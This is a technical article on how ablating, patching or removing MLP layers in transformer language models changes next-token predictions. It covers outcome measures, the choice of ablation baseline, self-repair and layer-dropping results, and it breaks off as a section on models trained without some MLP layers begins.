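# Effects of intervening on transformer MLP layers on next-token predictions

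## How an MLP layer affects the next token, and how a change in it is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. In a dense model, where every weight is used in every prediction, the MLP layers usually hold most of the weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts their share at two-thirds, with 8d² parameters in each MLP layer and 4d² in each attention layer, where d is the length of the vector at each position.

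Researchers study MLP layers by switching a layer off, replacing it with something simpler or changing some of its weights. They then run the model again on the same text and compare the two sets of predictions. Some want to learn what each part of the network does, while others want to reduce the computation it needs or correct a fact it has learned. The results depend a good deal on what they change and which measure they report, and studies differ on both.

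### From text to a prediction

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that still serves as a common test subject. An embedding matrix then supplies a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a chain of additions. Within one block, at position i:

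x_mid = x + Attn(x at positions 1 to i)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted sum of the vectors there, passes it through learned matrices and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A head can therefore bring information from "Eiffel" to the last token of the prompt. The MLP layer then processes each position's updated vector separately. In the Pythia family, however, the attention and MLP layers run in parallel, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes, so the MLP layer does not receive the attention output of its own block.

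Each layer takes as its input a normalised copy of the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift; RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction. One more normalisation follows the last block. After it the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per vocabulary token, turns the vector at the last position into one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

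p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes these last steps as y = Softmax(LN(h_L) W_U), where h_L is the final state of the residual stream. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

### Inside the MLP layer

The classic MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

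The matrix W_in maps the vector x, of length d, to a hidden vector that is usually four times as long. The function σ acts on each number in the hidden vector separately. It may be ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or the smoother GELU, which GPT-2 uses. W_out maps the result back to length d. The biases b_in and b_out are constant vectors that many recent models leave out. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into one and the layer would be a linear map.

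Each hidden unit is a neuron. Neuron i has an input weight vector (row i of W_in), an activation a_i (the number that comes out of σ) and an output weight vector v_i (column i of W_out). Written neuron by neuron, the layer is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i v_i + b_out

The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or about 36,000 in all.

Most current models use a gated form of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the computation with the product of two linear maps, one of which passes through the nonlinearity:

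MLP(x) = W_out · (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the SwiGLU variant, σ is the Swish function, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. After 524,288 training steps on a fill-in-the-gap task, the loss on unseen text was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with the plain ReLU layer. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood.

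A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the neuron can only add its output vector. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two factors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because when the gate is open it takes the sign of the other factor. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Switching it off may make a token more likely in one sentence and less likely in the next, so the average effect over a long text can be near zero even when neither effect is small. For this reason, a result about single neurons in GPT-2, which has no gates, needs to be tested again before it is applied to gated models such as Llama or Qwen.

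### How a neuron pushes a token up or down

Let u_t be the column of W_U that belongs to token t. When a neuron adds a_i v_i to the residual stream, it changes the logit of t directly by

a_i (v_i · u_t)

Ferrando and colleagues call this quantity the neuron's direct logit attribution. The dot product v_i · u_t is the same for every input, and it ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the neuron promotes each token. The activation a_i depends on the text and scales the neuron's contribution to each logit. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that this contribution multiplies the token's probability by exp(a_i v_i · u_t), before softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. For example, if a neuron has activation 2 and its output vector has dot product 0.5 with "Paris" and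 −0.25 with "Rome", it raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 and lowers that of "Rome" by 0.5. This multiplies the probability of "Paris" relative to "Rome" by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

This arithmetic ignores the final normalisation, which divides by the spread of the entire residual stream, so a layer that adds a very long vector shrinks the contribution of every other layer. Geva and colleagues (2022) left normalisation out of their derivation and checked separately that their findings hold with it. The arithmetic also ignores indirect effects, which is a larger omission. Later attention and MLP layers take the changed residual stream as input, so their outputs change too, and those changes feed into the final prediction. An early layer can therefore have a tiny direct effect but a very large total effect. Measuring the total effect requires running the model with the change in place.

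People still often describe these layers using an interpretation of the formula that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020. In it, the layer is a lookup memory whose input weight vectors are keys, which detect patterns in the text, and whose output weight vectors are values, which represent the tokens likely to follow. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. For each of 160 keys, annotators examined the 25 text fragments that activated it most, and they found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as time ranges or television shows. The link from keys to values was far weaker. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top token almost never matched the token that followed the fragment that most activated its key. In higher layers the match rate reached only 3.5%, though chance would give 0.0004%. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's own top token was not the top token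 of any single value. The 2022 paper looked at broader concepts instead of exact tokens. Annotators matched 55% of the top tokens of real value vectors in the same model to a concept, against 23% for random vectors (37% and 16% in GPT-2). More recently, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gave the interpretation some new support by comparing it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split activations into interpretable features. But Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the view that most neurons mix several concepts, and break each weight vector into several directions. The key-value interpretation remains useful for reading weights, but it no longer holds up as a description of a memory with one item per slot.

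### What to change, and where

An intervention on activations overwrites an internal value while the model runs, without changing the stored weights. The replacement may be zero (zero ablation), an average (mean ablation), the constant that does the least harm (optimal ablation), or a value from a run of the model on a different text (activation patching). For example, Geva and colleagues (2022) picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose output vectors favour words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of toxic ones fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

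An intervention on weights changes the stored numbers, so it applies to every text and every position until someone reverses it. Setting W_out and b_out to zero has exactly the same effect as replacing the layer's output with zero everywhere, but changing weights is usually not equivalent to replacing activations. For example, a small edit to a neuron's input vector shifts its activation by an amount that depends on the text, which no single replacement value can reproduce. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching and weight ablation depend on different quantities. Patching in one component's value from another run can flip a decision even when deleting any one component would not, so the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a component matters.

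The choice of positions matters just as much. Switching a layer off at every token is the simplest design, but the effect measured at any given token then combines the loss of the MLP output there with damage that attention carries over from earlier positions. Intervening at a single position separates the two. Since attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, a change at position 10 does not affect the predictions made at positions 1 to 9 but can affect every prediction from position 10 onward.

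In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject of a prompt, then restored the original MLP activations only at the subject's last token, in five neighbouring layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with another real one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. In other experiments, a quantity inside the model, called the trigger signal, determines which tokens the intervention applies to.

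### The outcome measures

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the effect of an ablation as the gap in performance between the ablated model and the full one. It measures performance by how closely predictions match the full model's, but performance can also be measured by how well the model predicts the token that actually came next. The two measures can give different results, because an intervention can change predictions a lot without making them worse on average. In the table, p is the original distribution over next tokens, q the distribution after the intervention, and c the correct token.

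| Measure | Definition | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −ln q(c), averaged over positions | correct token |
| Perplexity | exp(mean log loss) | correct token |
| Change in probability | q(c) − p(c) | correct token |
| Rank | 1 + number of tokens more likely than c | correct token |
| Top-1 agreement | share of positions where p and q have the same likeliest token | original prediction |
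| KL divergence | Σ_t p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)) | original prediction |
| Entropy | −Σ_t q(t) ln q(t) | none |

Ordinary pre-training minimises log loss, which is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. The loss is 0.69 nats when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 nats when the probability is 0.01. Perplexity expresses log loss on another scale, on which 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A fixed increase in log loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so the rise in perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3 in the toxicity experiment is an increase of 0.15 nats per token.

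Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence equals the average increase in log loss that the intervention would cause on text generated by the original model. It is never negative, because no intervention can lower the average log loss on that text. On real text, though, an intervention can lower log loss. A large KL divergence with an unchanged log loss means that the predictions changed but did not get worse on average.

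Top-1 agreement is easy to confuse with top-1 accuracy, the share of positions where the likeliest token is the correct one. A modified model can agree much less with the original model and still be as accurate. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over the vocabulary, regardless of which token is correct, so it helps distinguish between kinds of failure. When Lad and colleagues deleted the first block of a model, entropy became very high, so the model had not got stuck on one constant token, which would have produced low entropy.

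For prompts with a definite right and wrong answer, many studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen incorrect token. This metric is less suited to ordinary text, which rarely has a specific wrong answer to compare against.

### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose a model predicts the next token at two positions, A and B. With a certain MLP layer in place, the correct token gets probability 0.30 at A and 0.05 at B. Without the layer, it gets 0.40 at A and 0.01 at B. To compute the remaining measures, suppose also that the vocabulary has only three tokens, so there are two wrong tokens at each position. At A, removing the layer lowers the probability of one wrong token from 0.45 to 0.35 and leaves the other at 0.25. At B, it raises the probability of one wrong token from 0.92 to 0.96 and leaves the other at 0.03.

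| Measure | With the layer | Without it | Removal looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of correct token | 0.175 | 0.205 | helpful |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | helpful |
| Mean rank of correct token | 2 | 2 | neutral |
| Mean log loss | 2.10 | 2.76 | harmful |
| Perplexity | 8.2 | 15.8 | harmful |
| Mean entropy | 0.70 | 0.64 | (slightly more confident) |

All of these values are correct and come from the same two predictions. In terms of probability, the gain of 0.10 at A is larger than the drop of 0.04 at B. Log loss depends on ratios. The correct token became a third more likely at A, which lowers log loss by 0.29 nats, and five times less likely at B, which raises it by 1.61. KL divergence at B is only 0.04 nats because it weights each token by its original probability, which was just 0.05 for the correct token. KL divergence can therefore be low even when log loss rises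 sharply on tokens that already had a low probability.

Any intervention that makes a model overconfident can raise the mean probability of the correct token, even if it makes the log loss worse. For example, suppose a context is followed by token X 60% of the time and token Y 40% of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities gives the actual next token a mean probability of 0.52 and has a log loss of 0.67. A model that gives X a probability of 0.99 and Y 0.01 has a higher mean probability, 0.598, but a worse log loss, 1.85. A study that reports a rise in mean probability as an improvement therefore needs to report the log loss too.

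Probability also understates effects when it is near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Log loss also understates effects near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% requires an increase of 9.22 in the logit but changes the log-probability by only 0.01 nats. A probability close to zero has almost no room to fall, so measuring probability can miss a component that works against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests on GPT-2, a search by probability flagged only one of two attention heads that earlier work had found to work against the correct answer, while searches by logit difference and by KL divergence flagged both.

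Rank and top-1 measures change only when one token overtakes another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two experiments on models with about one billion parameters in which removing a circuit shrank the correct answer's lead in logits but left top-1 accuracy almost unchanged. Similarly, Lad and colleagues report that models keep 72–95% of their top-1 accuracy after losing a layer or having two neighbouring layers swapped, but a model can do this and still be much less sure of the tokens it gets right. The accuracy figure is therefore more informative alongside the KL divergence and loss that they recorded in the same runs.

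Average loss can also understate an intervention's effect. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), one ablation in the model Pythia 1B changed the loss by 1.95 standard deviations and the correct token's logit by 52.5. Judged by loss alone, the effect would have looked borderline. The paper recommends the correct token's logit as the main indicator, but this works better for comparisons with controls than for a single raw value, because a logit has no fixed zero and can rise together with all the others.

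Different measures can agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) ranked heads and neurons by KL divergence and then by a measure of similarity between internal vectors, and the top components were nearly the same. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many measures, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and they trust the logit difference most where the measures conflict. Ordinary text has no rival answer to compare against, so log loss is the better main measure for MLP interventions there. It covers every position and penalises false confidence. KL divergence is worth reporting as well because it can detect changes that cancel out in the loss.

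## Removing a whole MLP layer

Removing an MLP layer is simple because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can leave one output out of the sum and the remaining layers will still run. This is equivalent to replacing the output with zeros. Researchers can also replace it with other values, and the measured effect can differ several-fold depending on which they choose, so a removal result is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement used.

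### What replaces the missing output

Let A(x) be the layer's normal output on text x, and let M(x, a) be the model's prediction when the vector a takes the place of that output. The four common substitutes are:

| Method | Replacement for A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X)], the average output over many texts |
| Resample ablation | A(X′), the output on another text X′, picked at random |
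| Optimal ablation | a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

In the last row, M(X) is the intact model's prediction and L measures how far apart two predictions are, as KL divergence does. The constant a* keeps the ablated model's predictions as close to the original's as any constant can, on average over the texts. Because no formula gives a* directly, Li and Janson, who proposed the method, start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed.

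None of the four substitutes depends on x, so each one removes everything the layer had extracted from the text. Li and Janson call this loss of information deletion. They call the other source of harm spoofing, where the substitute itself may cause later layers to process the text as if it were a different text. The substitute may also form a combination with the rest of the residual stream that never occurred in training, and nothing in training ensured that later layers would predict sensibly from it. Damage from spoofing is poor evidence about what the removed layer contributed.

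Zeroing an MLP layer's output can remove a constant that later layers have always received, along with the part that depends on the text. Suppose the layer's output along one direction of the residual stream always lies between 9 and 11. The text changes this output by only about 1 unit, but zeroing removes all 10 or so. The measured damage then comes mostly from losing the constant. Mean ablation would keep the constant and remove only the variation.

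Replacing a layer's output with its mean can insert a value that no text produces. If the output is +5 on half of all texts and −5 on the other half, the mean is 0. Resampling always inserts a value that the layer produces on some text, but that value often doesn't fit the current text. For example, the layer's output for "Rome" may be added to a residual stream that otherwise represents "Paris".

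Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never shows a larger effect than zero, mean or resample ablation. Let g(a) be the average distance from the original predictions when the constant a replaces the layer's output. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g. Zero and mean ablation each give g at one particular constant, and resampling gives the average of g over many random replacements, so none of them can give a result below g(a*). Since all four methods delete the same information, any effect beyond g(a*) must come from spoofing.

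That excess can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention two people, repeat one name and leave the model to supply the other. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zeroing, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Zeroing made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. As a reference, the researchers replaced a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and little else. Component rankings under optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zeroing. These figures cover attention heads and MLP layers together, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and only 12 MLP layers, so the median mostly describes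 heads.

Optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for each layer and each kind of text, which may be one reason most studies of entire layers still set the layer's output to zero. These studies' figures are best read as upper estimates of the loss caused by missing information.

### How later layers respond

Removing a component can also understate its importance, because later components often change their output in a way that offsets part of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by separating two effects.

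The total effect of removing a layer is the change in a token's logit when all later layers recompute their outputs, and the direct effect is the change when they keep their original outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. If removal only disrupted the model's computation, the total effect would usually be at least as large as the direct effect.

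They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Run the intact model, pass each layer's output through the unembedding matrix separately, and note how much it adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed, so the contributions add up.
2. Replace one layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and let the rest of the model run as usual.
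3. Measure every later layer's contribution again. The sum of the changes is the compensatory effect:

CE = Σ_l [DE_ablated(l) − DE(l)]

Here DE(l) is the direct contribution of layer l, and the sum runs over all attention and MLP layers after the removed one.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the token that the model ranks first, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that had raised this logit was removed, the MLP layers lowered it less. At middle depths, the attention and MLP responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP share grew with depth, and it was almost the entire response when attention layer 23 was removed.

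Removing early layers had almost no direct effect on the logits but a large total effect. Removing the last layers had only a direct effect, because few later layers remained to be affected. A layer's direct contribution to the logits therefore poorly predicts the effect of removing it, except near the output.

The 70% figure comes from removing attention layers in one model on one kind of prompt, so it isn't an estimate of the repair that follows removing an MLP layer. Earlier work had attributed such backup behaviour to dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, but dropout can't explain the repair in this model, which was trained without it.

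Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define the amount of repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found repair in many late heads, but it varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens there was hardly any. On others it exceeded the original contribution, so that the correct token ended up with a higher logit than before.

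Part of the repair involves no change in any later attention or MLP layer. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, so the divisor in the final normalisation falls from S to S′ and everything else in the sum counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, measured from the average logit, and the removed head contributed 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50 because the divisor changed by 2%. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

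The choice of substitute matters here too. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one late head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The normalisation divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zeroing. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. So zeroing tends to overstate the damage to the prediction as a whole, but it can understate what a late component contributes to one logit. The distortion is probably larger for a whole MLP layer, which generally adds a longer vector than a single head does. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor fixed during the test.

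Most of the remaining repair they traced came from neurons in later MLP layers. If a head adds x to a token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x although the head's direct effect was x. Very few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons change from prompt to prompt, so a researcher couldn't find a fixed set of backups once and switch them off.

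### Repair or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose the earlier one all the time, and that removing the earlier component merely ends this opposition. They reject the idea, implied by the word "repair", that later layers detect damage and act on it.

To test this, they needed more than the two conditions "present" and "absent". They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then set these core neurons to graded values. At dose λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between. If a backup switched on when the signal was lost, the response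 of later components would stay flat for a while and then jump. Instead it followed a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is a later component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part of E that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is a constant. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero. Of those slopes, 52 were negative, which means these components oppose the core signal even in the intact model. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted responses at intermediate doses fairly well.

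The same scale shows why zero is an awkward substitute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the activation to 0 puts it below its value for the false statement, at a dose of −2, which reverses and exaggerates the signal instead of removing it.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping an activation for its value on another statement does not necessarily do so. The larger limitation is that Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, one answer position, and components selected for having output vectors that favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

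*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed "retrieval heads", attention heads that bring in information from earlier text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. By the tenth removal, the standing suppression had almost disappeared, which fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues. But certain backup heads contributed more after a full removal and not when the researchers cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads, so these backups seem to depend on changes elsewhere in the computation.

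*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant follow-up for MLP layers. It compares the vectors that neighbouring blocks add to the residual stream in unmodified models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, a block's vector pointed partly against the previous block's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second block cancels about a fifth of the first. Most of this opposition came from the MLP layers, whose output opposed that of both the previous MLP layer and the attention layer just before them.

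Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one block's contribution before it entered the next. The next block's output opposed the contribution more strongly when they doubled it and less strongly when they shrank it, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next block's output often reversed to point in the same direction as the removed vector. They caution that complete removal is far from normal use and may involve a separate mechanism.

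Removing an MLP layer from Llama 3 takes away a correction to the previous layer and also something that the next layer would have corrected. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. Researchers have run many of their removal experiments on GPT-2, but neither correction seems to happen systematically there, so a small effect from removing a layer in GPT-2 doesn't imply a small one in Llama.

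### Removal at different depths

Lad and colleagues give the broadest account of how effects vary with depth, although they zeroed or swapped whole blocks, not MLP layers alone. They tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models on random text from the Pile, a large public training set. Across most of the network, 72–95% of top-1 predictions survived, but removing the first block ruined every model's predictions. The last block also mattered, but its effect varied more between models. Swapping the last two blocks ruined predictions in some models and left GPT-2's largely intact.

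In the middle of the network, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the blocks' contributions matter more than their exact order. Lad and colleagues propose that the first block acts as an extension of the embedding, turning raw token vectors into the form that later blocks take as input. On that view, removing the first block loses information and also gives the remaining blocks inputs unlike any they had in training. Zero ablation doesn't separate these two kinds of damage, so one can't conclude from the collapse alone that the first block contributes more to prediction than the tenth.

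Removing a middle layer has relatively little effect, possibly because several blocks do overlapping work or because later blocks compensate for the loss. Lad and colleagues mention both explanations but do not decide between them.

We also can't tell from removing a whole block how much of the damage comes from losing its MLP layer. The total isn't even an upper limit, because removing the MLP layer alone can do more damage than removing the whole block, as the next set of results shows.

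### MLP layers compared with attention layers

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed attention layers, MLP layers and whole blocks from the same models, without any retraining. To choose which ones to remove, they scored each by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream:

S = 1 − cos(X, Y)

X is the residual stream before the layer, and Y is the stream after it. The lowest-scoring layers were removed in a single step, and accuracy was averaged over eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

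| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 4 attention layers | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| 8 attention layers | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 4 MLP layers | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 8 MLP layers | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 4 whole blocks | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| 8 whole blocks | 60.7 | 58.6 |

Removing eight MLP layers lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 6.3 points and Mistral-7B's by 16.9, whereas removing eight attention layers lowered the models' scores by half a point or less.

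Mistral did worse without eight MLP layers than without eight whole blocks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it got 33.6% correct without the MLP layers and 63.9% without the blocks. The researchers scored blocks and MLP layers separately, so they may have removed MLP layers at different depths in the two cases. Another possible reason is that MLP layers partly cancel the output of the attention layer before them, as Patrawala and colleagues found. Removing a block takes out both layers, while removing only the MLP layer leaves the attention output uncancelled. Either way, removing an MLP layer alone may do harm even if removing its whole block does not.

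An MLP layer is also bigger than an attention layer, so part of the difference might reflect the number of weights removed. In Llama-2-13B, 16 attention layers hold about as many weights as eight MLP layers. Removing 16 attention layers lowered the average by 2.1 points, a third of the loss from removing eight MLP layers, so size explains some of the gap but not most of it. Comparing an MLP layer with a single attention head is misleading for the same reason, since the MLP layer has 24 times as many weights in the smallest GPT-2.

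The selection score is a weaker point of the study. It favours removing layers that change the direction of the residual stream only slightly, but a slight change can still determine which of two tokens the model predicts. Removing other sets of eight MLP layers may therefore do less harm than removing the sets in the table. The effect also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Without eight MLP layers, Llama-2-13B's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, barely moved (55.1 to 54.5), but its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 80.7 to 63.4. All of these figures are accuracies, so they don't give the change in next-token log loss.

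The journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion and offers reasons for it. Removing half of LLaMA-3-70B's attention layers reduced its performance by 1.8%. Removing MLP layers was catastrophic, which the researchers attribute to a loss of distinctions between tokens. They argue that attention is redundant because each position draws on few others, the vectors at different positions are already similar, and attention outputs are small compared with the residual stream. They found the same redundancy in models with random weights, so it comes at least partly from the architecture rather than training.

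Removing attention layers does harm some models, though. In the 2024 experiments, the smaller Llama-3-8B's score fell from 67.6 to 55.4 without half of its attention layers. The two studies indicate that these models depend more on their MLP layers than on their attention layers, layer for layer and, in the one case where the figures allow the comparison, weight for weight.

### Different tokens, different costs

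Averaging over all positions can hide where a model depends on an MLP layer. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, preprint, November 2026) separates text tokens from image tokens in Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer Google model. The paper is mainly about unstable training, but an appendix reports a simple removal experiment. The model received CT scans and had to state the position of a marked liver lesion. Lee zeroed the MLP outputs in selected layers and measured the log loss on 80 correct answers. The intact model's loss was 0.653.

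| MLP outputs zeroed in | At | Change in log loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 19–21 | text tokens | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21 | image tokens | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21 | all tokens | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 4–6 | image tokens | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 10–12 | image tokens | +0.082 | 58 of 80 |
| Layers 13–15 | image tokens | +0.011 | 38 of 80 |
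| Layers 16–18 | image tokens | +0.026 | 41 of 80 |
| Layers 22–24 | image tokens | +0.040 | 43 of 80 |
| Layers 28–30 | image tokens | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Layers 40–42 | image tokens | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

A rise of 0.678 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens roughly halved. A rise of 0.044 nats means that it fell by about 4%. Image tokens made up the great majority of each prompt, so the removal with the smaller rise covered far more positions.

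Part of the gap is structural. The model writes its answer at text positions, so the MLP output at an image token can affect the answer only if a later attention layer carries it there. By layer 19, attention may already have collected most of the image information the answer requires, which would also explain why the same removal is so damaging in layers 4–6. The heavy damage in layers 40–42 doesn't fit this explanation, and Lee does not account for it.

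At image tokens, removing an early or late MLP layer harms predictions more than removing a middle one, the same pattern Lad and colleagues found for whole blocks. At text tokens, removing three middle MLP layers did considerable harm. Lee did not test other depths at text tokens, so we don't yet know whether removing early or late layers there would do even more harm or whether the pattern is different.

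The effects of removing single layers also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. At image tokens, zeroing layer 19 alone changed the loss by +0.003, layer 20 by −0.058 and layer 21 by −0.002, for a sum of −0.057, but zeroing all three together changed it by +0.044. If the three layers do overlapping work, any one can be removed with little harm while the other two remain, so testing one layer at a time will make all three look dispensable.

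Without layer 20 at image tokens, the loss got worse on only 22 of the 80 answers. A split this uneven is hard to attribute to chance, even with several rows to pick from. *PragWorld* (2025), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about conversations, calls a layer "harmful" if accuracy rises without it and "useful" if accuracy falls. It zeroes each MLP layer in turn at every position, and a single changed answer can decide the label. Even a reliable gain would apply only to the task tested. Lee's model had not been trained on CT scans of this kind, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning cut its loss by about half, so a crude change had plenty of room to help by accident. Lee warns against concluding that these MLP layers are unused in general.

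### Models trained without some MLP layers

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models from scratch with MLP layers missing at some depths, whereas the experiments above all remove something from a finished model. They widened the remaining MLP layers to match the parameter count of a standard model and kept attention in every layer. They varied the share of layers with an MLP from 10% to 90%, and placed these layers at the start, middle or end of the network.

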